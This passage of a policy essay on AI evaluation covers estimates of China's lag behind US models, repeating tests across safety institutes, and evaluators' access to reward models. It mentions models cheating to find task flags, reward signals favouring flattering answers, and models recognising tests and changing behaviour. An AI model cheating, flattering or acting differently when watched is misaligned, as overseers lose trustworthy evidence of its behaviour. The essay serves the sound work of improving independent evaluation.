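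Other estimates of the lag are mostly shorter. DeepSeek acknowledges a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, which considers this broadly consistent with estimates of about seven months for China as a whole. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. NIST's estimate of eight months is therefore at the high end but not far from the rest. NIST's summary makes the disagreement look larger than it is by comparing its eight months with a lag of about two months on DeepSeek's benchmark data, without mentioning the 3 to 6 months that DeepSeek acknowledges.

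### Running the same test in several institutes

People would need to rely less on any one government if several could run the same test and get similar results. The UK and US institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly, and they published evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 late that year. The AI Security Institute also lists a July 2025 international exercise on testing agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Its stated purpose was to improve testing methods, which has to come before any joint ranking of models. In February 2026 the international network published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, its reflections on a recent meeting, and its guide to best practice followed in July.

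Two evaluators can run different tests under the same benchmark name. The American centre warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because instructions, scaffolds and token budgets differ. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. The complaint is plausible, but the article is weak evidence of what the companies said, because it gives the wrong year for AISI's founding.

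Institutes need to share their results and transcripts for each task, as well as their totals, to find out whether a difference in scores comes from the set-up. Suppose two institutes run the same model on the same 100 tasks, and it solves 60 at the first and 50 at the second. If they compare only the totals, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But suppose they compare task by task and find that the model solved 15 tasks only at the first institute and 5 only at the second. If the set-ups were equivalent, each of those 20 tasks would be equally likely to be solved at either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. They could then read the 20 pairs of transcripts to find the cause.

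Comparing results task by task requires sharing hidden tasks and sometimes dangerous transcripts, which is easier between close allies than across a wide network. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A standard that fixed the token budget, the scaffold and the number of attempts would remove some of the differences without revealing any tasks.

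### Access to reward models and training signals

All of these arrangements concern finished models. In a 2024 essay, Lambert described reward models as "almost nonexistent in the open". Many open ones have appeared since, but the leading developers still mostly keep theirs private, so public leaderboards provide little information about the reward models behind the most widely used chatbots.

Recent proposals for outside scrutiny would not necessarily let evaluators see reward signals. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for third-party evaluators with permanent access to verify safety measures. Companies have also made voluntary commitments at the White House on internal evaluations, independent external audits and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. The Commons committee wants statutory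 access to models. A developer could satisfy the wording of each by giving evaluators the finished model and some documents, so whether they see any reward signals will depend on the detailed terms.

The case for letting evaluators see reward signals is strongest when they want to know why a model behaves as it does. AISI suspects that training methods explain why some developers' models cheat more than others, but it can't confirm this from the finished models alone. With the reward signals, it could score records of cheating, honest success and honest failure. Suppose a signal gives 1 whenever a model finds the flag and 0 otherwise. Cheating would then score as high as honest success and higher than honest failure, which would be good evidence that training had encouraged it.

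Evaluators could also catch some faults before training spreads them. In the earlier example of the user who wants to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant, the flattering answer scored higher once the primary signal's weight fell below about 62%. An evaluator who had only the primary reward model would miss the problem, because that reward model hadn't changed. Evaluators would need access to every signal, its weight and a sample of the training prompts.

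Another reason to examine the reward model is that a finished model can recognize a test and change its behavior, while an ordinary reward model only returns a score and has much less scope to do so. However, those scores show what training rewards, not what the policy has learned. Among reasonably good reward models, benchmark results also predict the outcome of RLHF poorly, so access to the reward model is better suited to diagnosing faults than to deciding whether a model passes.

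Developers have reasons to refuse. A reward model is distilled from a large and expensive collection of preference labels, and a rival could use it to train a competing model. This objection is strongest against Elon Musk's proposal that competing companies test one another's models before release. It is weaker against a government institute, but every extra copy is another target for thieves, and Budd's letter lists the theft of technology by adversaries among the risks that the government can't ignore. AISI's failure to contain its July test gives developers another reason to hesitate before sharing anything sensitive.

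A developer could answer most of these concerns by keeping the reward model on its own computers and returning only scores. RewardBench 2 without its Ties items would require about 7,000 scores. Unlimited queries would be riskier because an outside tester could use the scores to train a copy of the private reward model, much as Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on 90,000 pairs labelled by a gold model. Capping the number of queries would make copying harder.

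The evaluator would also need to confirm that the reward model it was given was the one used in training. It could pick random answers from the training logs, watch the developer score them again, and compare the results with the logged rewards. A developer could also falsify the logs, but that would take much more effort than substituting a reward model that scores answers better.

Under such an arrangement, a government institute could run an academic benchmark on reward models that academics can't access, and add hidden items of its own. Anyone could inspect the public items. If a reward model scored much lower on hidden items of similar difficulty, that would suggest its developer had tuned it to the public ones.
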